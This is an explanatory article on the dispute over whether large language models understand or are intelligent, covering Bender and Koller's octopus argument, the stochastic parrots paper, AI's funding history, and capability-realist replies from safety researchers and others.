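# The disagreement over whether large language models are genuinely intelligent, and why it divides people who argue about AI

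## What the disagreement is about and who takes part in it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2020, people who know the technology well have disagreed about whether these systems understand anything and whether it is honest to call them intelligent.

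On 25 March 2025, Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck, who take opposite sides in this disagreement, shared a stage in California. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had co-written the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models. Bubeck, of OpenAI, had claimed in a 2023 paper he led to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as versatile as a person) in one of these models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender would not use the term "artificial intelligence" and called what the systems do "automation". She argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because the person reading it makes sense of it. Bubeck also disliked the term "AI", but because he thinks that LLMs are intelligent in a different way from humans and that the field needs better words for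 this.

Test scores could not have settled the matter, because neither Bender nor Bubeck accepted them as proof of understanding. Bender said that a test covers only a small part of the world, and that good output may show only how closely a system models its training data, so companies should stop hiding that data. Bubeck said that the only way to judge understanding is to talk to the system and probe how deep it can go. Bender advised the audience to refuse to use the tools, above all in schools, hospitals and courts, while Bubeck advised them to try the tools and see whether they help.

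### Building and using an LLM

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness"; the pieces need not mean anything. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these through many layers that update each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage. At the end, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

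Next-token prediction is the task of getting those probabilities right. The training program looks up which token came next in the document and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half receives a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it one in a thousand receives about 6.9. The program then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over a large share of the public internet. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can use as much of it as they can collect and afford to process. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

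After this stage, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They also have people rate its outputs, then adjust the model towards what the raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Another round of training uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and training reinforces the kinds of steps that tend to lead to correct answers. The industry calls the resulting systems "reasoning models". Keller and Eisenmann put "reason" in quotation marks when they describe these steps, but report that the steps improve performance on logic tasks.

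The last ingredient is a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, rather than a kind of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. To fix a software fault, for example, the harness passes the model the error report, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and feeds back the result. This loop continues until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The same arrangement lets a model browse the web or exchange messages with other models.

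Much of how LLMs are now trained and used is newer than the phrase "stochastic parrot". When Bender and her co-authors wrote their paper in 2020, the Transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was three years old, and next-token training at large scale had just produced OpenAI's GPT-3. Learning from human ratings had been a research method since 2017, but the work that used it to make general instruction-following models came out in 2022. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and 2025, and capable agents mostly after that. The parrot paper was about systems that had gone through next-token training and little else. Someone who says today that an LLM just predicts the next token describes that stage accurately but leaves out the later ones. Critics reply that the later stages only adjust the same probabilities, and that even an agent still emits one token at a time.

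### Four questions that people run together

The most ordinary of the questions is what the systems can do. In principle, people can answer it by giving the systems tasks and looking at the results, but choosing fair tasks is hard.

Whether the systems understand what they write is a separate question from whether their answers are correct, since a correct answer can come from something other than understanding. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of interviews that the magazine *Undark* published in September 2026, relays an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. ChatGPT can explain how to repair a dishwasher and advise pressing the red button to the left of the door. If there are two red buttons, a person will look at the machine and probably work out which one the instructions meant, but the model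 might not be able to apply its own advice. Mitchell offers this as a point about what intelligence involves, but it is also a prediction about performance that someone could test by showing the model a photo of such a dishwasher.

The third question is whether the systems are intelligent, and the answer depends heavily on the definition. Anima Anandkumar, another of the computer scientists in those interviews, defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings, and sees no reason to deny it to systems that do both. Her main example is a weather model, which is not an LLM. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is any single ability called intelligence, in people or machines, because the skills grouped under that name can interfere with each other. Wanting a quick result, for example, is different from wanting to explore. Bender rejects the question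 as badly posed. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and notes that it now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs and automatic transcription as well as LLMs.

In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a short commentary on the same interviews, Downes (2026) complains that most of the experts call human and machine intelligence fundamentally different without explaining how they differ. He suspects that they do not know, because nobody can yet say how people attach meaning to words. His complaint seems fair, but if nobody knows how people do this, it is also hard to be confident that a machine does the same.

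Whether machines feel anything is a different dispute with its own literature, and the argument over intelligence can proceed without settling it. Bender's objection concerns meaning, and a program that could outplan its makers would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like from the inside to be someone, and access consciousness, which means only that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything. Some philosophers would not separate understanding from feeling, because they hold that words can mean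 something only to a being with experiences.

### Three groups

The critics come from two fields. One is linguistics, where Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of words alone. The other is research on fairness in AI. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen says that field gained momentum in 2016 from work that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing software. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender and Gebru wrote the parrot paper with two others. Justen thinks the fairness researchers have since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to AI's energy use, use of copyrighted work and effect on critical thinking. Not everyone in that opposition has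 a theory of meaning, but they commonly suspect that grand claims about AI benefit AI companies. Duran (2026) introduces an interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether talk of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize resources and consolidate power.

Safety researchers have an odder history, which Justen, who works at a journalism centre supported by a major funder of AI safety, begins around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of people who hoped technology would remove the limits of human life. Eliezer Yudkowsky became prominent there as a teenager. Around 1998 he declared that the meaning of life, for the time being, was to reach the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence takes off, as fast as possible. A few years later he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent. He never found an answer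 that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. His blog grew into the online community LessWrong, and its concerns spread to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was sceptical at first but made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. Safety researchers also have close ties to the AI industry. In 2010, for example, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major investor.

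Accelerationists organised last, partly in reaction to earlier groups. "Effective accelerationism" appeared on Twitter in late 2022, around an anonymous account that said thermodynamics pushes the universe towards greater intelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The movement's followers fear that governments will use AI rules to control people and established companies will use them to shut out small rivals. They also point to the cures and discoveries that would be lost through delay. Justen reports that fewer people have claimed the label since 2024, but that the outlook persists in the "Tech Right" around President Trump, with David Sacks as its leading figure in government.

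| | Are the abilities real, general and growing? | Should someone restrain the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | No, or much less than the companies claim | Yes |
| Safety researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerationists | Yes | No |

So safety researchers share their estimate of the technology with people they oppose on policy, and they agree on much policy with critics who think that estimate is hype. Both agreements are limited. Critics and safety researchers both distrust companies that gain power without being accountable for the harm they do, but when the risk of extinction made front-page news in 2023, critics asked why a speculative danger was getting the attention that present harms deserved. They also differ in temperament. The typical safety advocate, Justen remarks, likes technology and "loves a good Waymo ride", while the critics tend to despise the products themselves. Safety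 researchers are also split over Anthropic, which some consider the most careful of the leading developers and others consider hypocritical.

The table also leaves out the many people who hold a view on the first column without belonging to any of the groups. Bubeck, for example, said nothing at the museum that makes him an accelerationist or a safety researcher. Some critics have also changed their view on the first column. Writing as a critic in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) grants that agents have brought real improvements but expects the companies to exaggerate them before selling shares to the public.

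### From 2020 to December 2026

- **2020.** GPT-3 showed that next-token training on enough text yields a model that can handle many tasks it had no specific training for. In December Gebru left Google in a conflict over the parrot paper, and the press coverage listed on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page began that week, three months before the paper's presentation at a conference.
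- **2021.** Seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, and founded Anthropic.
- **Late 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **2023.** GPT-4 followed in March. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training anything stronger, and later that spring the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bender, meanwhile, became a public figure. Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, profiled her for *New York* magazine as the linguist worried about what happens when people forget that a chatbot is not human.
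- **2025.** LLMs performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to penalise states that regulate AI, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.
- **2026.** Agents came into wide use. Bender and Margaret Mitchell, two of the four people who wrote the parrot paper, each published an update on it, and Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, called the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, the language in which a computer checked every step, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

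As of December 2026, the strongest systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations.

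## The critics' case: form without meaning, and intelligence as a marketing claim

The critics rely mainly on two arguments. One, from linguistics, is about what a system can learn from text. The other is about who gains when people call software intelligent. Bender has made both, and people can easily answer one and believe they have answered the other.

The linguistic argument began with a 2018 Twitter quarrel over whether a machine could learn what language means from its form alone, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Bender and Koller then developed the argument in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*.

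### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language: sounds, marks on a page, bytes in a file. Meaning, for them, is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. E × I contains every conceivable pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker could really use e to convey i. "It's cold in here" appears in several of these pairs, since one person may say it to report the temperature and another to get a window shut. The intents concern something other than words, such as the window, a bank balance or an imaginary world that the speaker has in mind.

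Understanding is the step from an expression (e) to the speaker's intent (i). A woman who hears "It's cold in here" first recovers its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every use. She then uses the situation and her guesses about the speaker to work out what he intended.

A language model's training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them. With enough text, a learner can discover very precisely which expressions follow which, but Bender and Koller argue that such data give too little signal to learn which intents go with which expressions. More text does not help, because it adds only more expressions.

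Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without any record of what the programs did when they ran. The model is then asked to run a program and report the result. In another example, the model gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller point out that children do not seem to learn language from form alone either. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl found that American infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker who interacted with them, but not from recordings.

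Bender and Koller's conclusion applies only to systems trained on form. They allow that a machine could learn meaning from data that paired form with something else, to the extent that this other data represented what speakers intend.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is superb at statistics. In time he can predict very accurately how B will answer A's messages. He notices that some words appear in similar places and can often replace each other. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, pretending to be B.

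This works for a while because A and B mostly exchanged news of their daily lives, and small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one, and asks how his turned out and what he would improve. O knows coconuts and rope only as signals in a cable, so he cannot build one. But he remembers that B tended to respond to such messages with praise, so he praises the idea. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that she would then have supplied all the meaning herself, because she takes the praise to be about her catapult and O had no catapult in mind.

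Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon out of them. This is a new problem about physical objects, so O has nothing useful to send. If A survived long enough, she would discover that O was posing as B.

The catapult episode illustrates how a person can interpret a reply and be satisfied with it even though nobody meant anything by it. Good chatbot answers cannot refute that, since a better answer only gives the reader more to interpret. In the bear episode, Bender and Koller predict that a learner with access only to form will fail when someone needs help with something new. They tried a similar plea on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and printed its replies in an appendix. Those replies would not have helped A, but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks.

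A defender of the argument can say that O overheard only two people, while a chatbot was trained on many wilderness manuals, so the bear is not new to it. Bender and Koller already grant that a learner with a great deal of text might keep producing passable answers, but they argue that people constantly form new intents, so it would have to memorise an endless number of message-reply pairs. This assumes that a system that has not learned meaning can only memorise. If a model handles problems unlike any in its training text, then either it has learned part of M or solving new problems does not require M. Critics can accept the second option, but then the bear example is not evidence about whether a system has learned meaning, and the argument rests only on its definition of meaning.

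### The parrot paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) started from this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and asked why people so readily find meaning in machine-generated text.

Their answer begins with how people read. Writers rely on knowledge they share with their readers, and readers rely on some idea of what the writer knows and wants. Readers therefore form a rough picture of the writer even when they have no idea who it is, and out of habit they do the same when a program produced the words. The paper reprints an example, a biography that GPT-3 wrote of Dmitry Utkin, a commander of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, complete with dates, postings and a seat in parliament. The biography reads as if someone had looked him up, but Utkin never sat in parliament.

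"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that occurred in its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and making no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues respond to the objection that developers can steer a model towards a topic or style. They argue that steering is different from communicative intent, and that the test is whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of its output. A company that accepted liability for everything its chatbot wrote would therefore go some way towards passing the test without changing the model.

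The paper also cites experiments. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied BERT, a Google language model that had scored 77 per cent on a test of how well it understood arguments, three points below untrained people. They found that it relied on words, such as "not", that hinted at the right answer. When they rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

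Most of the paper is about other harms of ever larger models. On energy, Bender and colleagues quote an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody is building comparable ones in Dhivehi. The estimate covered an automated search through many network designs, which is far more than an ordinary training run, and David Patterson and colleagues at Google later put the real figure for that search at about 3.2 tonnes. The question about the Maldives does not depend on the number, though it matters less if the number is small.

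The paper's argument about data has held up better. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. The makers of another large data set removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues expected this to remove pornography but also much of what LGBTQ people had written on their own sites. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

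They also worried about what happens when people trust fluent output. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". These concerns do not depend on a theory of meaning, because skewed data would still be a problem in a system that understood every word.

### What Bender and Mitchell wrote in 2026

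By 2026 many people were using "stochastic parrot" to judge AI in general, and Margaret Mitchell and Bender tried to narrow its use in their updates. Mitchell, who had signed the original as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published hers, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, on Medium in March. She pointed out that the phrase applies only to LLMs, and that AI systems have other parts, such as the harness in a coding agent. She defended the phrase as a guard against treating machines as human. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a hostile essay on LessWrong, accepts that this is a real danger but disputes that the inventors of the phrase had it in mind.

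Bender followed in May with *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, also on Medium. She wrote that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, and that it is aimed at people's conduct. She also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in a very thin way. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told *IEEE Spectrum* in June that the phrase was not an insult and had never been a label for all AI.

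If the phrase "stochastic parrot" only describes how a language model works, no test score can refute it, but it also doesn't help predict what a model will fail at. People had some reason to read it as a scientific claim, however. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" stated in 2021 that no language understanding was taking place and that careful experiments could show this. Even in her 2026 article on the term "artificial intelligence", Bender offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that LLMs reason, which is that the system repeatedly outputs likely next words and the testers interpret this as reasoning.

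The concession about images follows from the definition. A photograph is outside language, so a photograph with a caption resembles the pairs that make up M. It is presumably a weak example, because the picture shows the dog but not what the caption's writer wanted to say about it. The same reasoning also applies to code. The Java learner was stuck because it never found out what programs do, and training on code that a computer runs and checks supplies some of that information, even if only whether the code passes. The 2020 argument is about systems that learn from form alone, and few of today's leading systems still fit that description.

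Salvaggio, who reads the parrot passage sympathetically, would not accept that this changes much. A model can now check whether a train has left, he writes, but it receives the timetable as more text and responds with text. This argument seems hasty, because a clerk in a windowless office also learns about the train from text, and we do not doubt that she knows it has left. Critics would reply that the clerk, unlike the model, has seen trains. Salvaggio has the most trouble with the 2021 claim that the output is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry uses human ratings to adjust these systems to an imagined reader.

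### A name that attracts money

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding application. He and three colleagues wanted money for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College on programming languages, artificial neurons, self-improving machines and several other problems. Bender says the name gave the funder one thing to pay for and kept the group apart from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field, cybernetics. The applicants conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender argues that calling this a conjecture let them avoid supporting it or defining its terms.

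Funding then rose and fell with the promises. The American and British governments cut it after official reports in 1966 and 1973 found great enthusiasm and poor results. Bender told KQED in 2025 that the money came first from research funders, then from the Department of Defense, and now largely from venture capital. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that by "AI", companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Bender's own article puts global investment in AI at $252.3 billion for 2024, and reports that AI companies took 64 per cent of the money that went to American start-ups in the first half of 2025.

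Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna turned this history into a book, *The AI Con* (2025). In a passage quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR*, they call "AI" a marketing term that people use when they stand to profit from making others believe their technology resembles a human being. They summarize the book in Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, where their first point is that the technology behind the current hype rests on a "parlor trick".

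Conversation made software seem intelligent long before LLMs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with a few simple rules. It answered "You hate me" by asking what made the user think so, and might respond to the word "everybody" by asking whom she had in mind. Weizenbaum assumed that anyone who saw the rules would lose the illusion, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to the program, and psychologists discussed using it to give more people therapy. Bender thinks that LLMs, though far more complex, create the same illusion, and that the label "AI" then makes other products more credible by associating them with chatbots that seem to understand. One example is software that claims to spot criminals from photographs of their faces.

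Talk of autonomous machines also draws attention away from the people who do the work behind them and from those who make the decisions and would like to avoid blame. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, points to the sociologist Antonio Casilli's research on the hidden labour behind automation. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline in effect told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal made the airline pay.

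One part of Bender's argument looks dated. She writes that the systems called AI are all separate and built for particular purposes, so the appearance of one flexible learner is an illusion. This is fair for protein-structure prediction and older chess programs. But her list also includes translation and conversation, and a single LLM does both, along with summarising and programming. She and her co-authors had noted in 2021 that language models could take on new tasks after seeing very few examples.

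### How the two arguments support each other

The linguistic argument is a reason to think the sales pitch is false, and the habit of imagining a mind behind fluent text explains why customers believe it anyway. The argument about money helps the critics respond to the many well-informed people who disagree with them. If those people's employers and funders profit from generous interpretations of test results, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence.

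Each argument could hold even if the other failed. If a future chatbot understood everything it read, a company could still use the chatbot's prestige to sell worthless software for screening job applicants, and could still blame the software when a rejected applicant complained. The octopus would still not understand coconuts if nobody had ever made money from language models.

The argument about money cannot show that the technology fails to work. British railways worked even though promoters swindled investors in them in the 1840s.

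### Does text carry meaning after all?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill attack the definition. People understand many words for things that do not exist or that nobody can point to. Piantadosi and Hill argue that such words get their meaning from a conceptual role, the way one concept connects with others. Someone can know what a widow is without having met one, because she knows how widows relate to marriage and death. People's writing reflects these connections, so a model that learned them would have learned an important part of meaning.

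Bender and Koller had already granted some of this. They wrote that BERT had probably learned something about meaning in the way that grammar captures something about it, usefully but incompletely. The disagreement is then partly about how much is missing, which William Merrill and colleagues have tried to work out mathematically.

Merrill published *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Speakers who avoid redundancy will rarely add the second sentence to the first. A model that has learned the exact probabilities of such speakers' text therefore contains information about which sentences entail which, and a formula can extract it. Entailment concerns truth, so a learner could get this part of meaning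 from form.

The proof assumes a perfect model and speakers who never waste words. In a 2024 follow-up, Merrill and others tried a similar test on real models, and it detected entailment well above chance. But in real text an entailed sentence was more likely to follow, the opposite of what the theory predicted. They suggested that this is because people repeat themselves to explain things. So the text did contain information about entailment, but the original account of how it got there was wrong.

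An earlier paper by Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), gives the critics more support. It considers a learner that sees statements about which expressions have equal values, like the checks programmers write into code. The learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing if each expression has the same value in every context, but if values depend on context, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this. Natural language has many words, such as "she" and "here", whose reference depends on context.

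These results contradict the strong claim that text gives a learner no route to meaning, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that text alone gives only part of it. Critics can also argue from intent, since knowing that two cats imply one cat is different from knowing why somebody mentioned her cats. They have to make this argument carefully, because Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, whereas Salvaggio notes that much of the internet consists of people doing just that. He answers that the data preserve the words of these exchanges but not the intent behind them.

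Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied differently in 2022, tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers. Bender answers that people have always pictured the mind as the machinery of their day. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulics and Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, so the computer may be one more passing metaphor. This history is a good reason not to take the comparison for granted, though it does not show that the comparison is wrong.

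### Why people keep using a fake

Critics offer several explanations for why customers would keep paying for AI products if the intelligence is an illusion. ELIZA's users were enthusiastic too, so enthusiasm doesn't prove understanding. Bender also cites Deborah Raji and colleagues, who collected documented failures of AI products and found that most writing on AI, including proposals to regulate it, assumes that the products work. And the person who uses a product is often not the person who chose it. A commentary in Scroll.in says that managers adopt LLMs because they fear being left behind. The commentary agrees with the critics that the thinking is an illusion but calls attacking the "intelligence" a losing move, since in many fields a simulation of thinking is good enough.

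Bender herself has been much harsher about whether LLMs are useful. In a 2024 lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. Taken literally, this is wrong, because an LLM's answers, unlike the toy's, depend closely on the question, and training that rewards solutions that pass checks makes correct ones more likely. She may have meant that an LLM has no concern for truth and so produces true and false answers by the same process. That claim is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to expect the answers to be bad.

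The comparison with ELIZA works best where nobody checks the output, as in companionship or routine reports that few people read. It works much less well when a programmer gives an agent a faulty program and gets back one that passes its tests. She may imagine a mind behind the agent's messages, but that doesn't explain how the program was repaired. Critics can still say that calculators are useful without understanding arithmetic, and that "automation" is the right word for both calculators and agents. But then their charge of hype has to be about how companies describe their products, and they can no longer argue that the products will fail because they lack understanding.

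## The case that the capabilities are real, as safety researchers and accelerationists make it

Most safety researchers and accelerationists could accept Bender's view that "automation" is a better word than "intelligence" for what LLMs do, because their argument is about what the automation can bring about. They think a system has to model what a text is about to predict it really well, and that developers have made these systems steadily more capable by adding computing power and training. They also think a cure for cancer, or a catastrophe, would be just as real if the machine that produced it understood nothing. This view, capability realism, leaves open whether anyone should slow the technology down.

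### Intelligence as a kind of work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic safety researchers, define intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all are engines because they turn some other kind of energy into motion. By this definition, the stock market does a little of the work of intelligence, since share prices forecast company results better than nearly any person can. So does the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board towards checkmate. Yudkowsky and Soares don't mind if other people use the word differently.

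Prediction is the easier half to measure, because it can be scored objectively without a theory of meaning. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure that the sky will be blue. If we paid her in proportion to the probability she gave to the right answer, she would earn an average of 0.8 by claiming certainty and only 0.68 by being honest. The logarithmic penalty that engineers use to train LLMs removes this incentive to exaggerate. Her average penalty is about 0.50 if she says 80 per cent and about 0.93 if she says 99 per cent.

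People can also score LLMs this way on predictions of events that have not happened yet, when the answers cannot be in the training text. The forecasting writer Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its test, and in August a bot was leading a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but other people run the test and the tournament.

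In February 2026, four academics went further and argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that today's LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and look for breadth across fields and depth within them. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into levels, with ordinary conversation at the bottom, olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in the middle, and revolutionary discoveries at the top. They think that LLMs have reached the middle level, and that we credit people with intelligence on much weaker evidence.

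Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of Chen and colleagues' answers to objections. To the complaint that LLMs do nothing until someone asks, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi would have been intelligent if it had given accurate answers. To the complaint that LLMs have no bodies, they reply that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A commenter, Daniel Story, objected that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric when someone points to human tasks that involve moving about. His objection seems right, though it weakens the claim that LLMs' intelligence is general more than the claim that they have any particular ability.

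Other critics reject the whole approach. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces it to functionalism, a disputed theory of mind. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog, argues that doing well on tasks is not enough evidence of general intelligence. A capability realist can give up the term "general intelligence" because she cares about the abilities.

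### What it takes to predict text

Bender and Koller argued that text contains too little information for a learner to recover what people mean by it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues instead that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer can easily produce such a line by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to find its factors, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist who writes up a result only has to report what happened in the laboratory, but a model that predicts the results section would have to work it out.

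So the skill of the people who wrote the training text doesn't limit the skill that training can reward. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. If the text is a conversation, those processes include the speakers' thoughts.

This argument about incentives doesn't establish that any model has responded to them. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT models would not factor large numbers this way. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular network will reach. A model might also get most of the available reward from shallow regularities, as BERT did by relying on the word "not". But the argument does remove one common reason for expecting LLMs to stop at the level of a well-read person. By 2024, one commenter observed,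 the question was becoming less relevant because developers no longer trained models only to predict what people had written.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander objects to the phrase "just a next-token predictor", arguing that the training task does not tell us what goes on inside the trained system, in people or in machines. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Brains may also learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, according to a theory called predictive coding, yet a person who meets a tiger predicts the pounce by knowing things about tigers.

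Alexander's example is mundane, which makes it more convincing. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and rotates such curves to compare that position with the length of the line. This is next-token prediction, but it involves something like measuring. A table of which words follow which could not do this. Alexander's comparison with brains is weaker, because predictive coding is still only a theory and because a wrong prediction can injure a person but only slightly increases a model's penalty in its first stage of training.

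### Growth, and who saw it coming

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the prediction penalty changes as developers use more computing power for training. It fell along a smooth curve, by roughly 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. The curve did not show which abilities would appear at which point, but realists bet that useful ones would keep arriving as the penalty fell. They later made the same bet about newer methods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares the launch of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami, while most people on the beach carried on as before.

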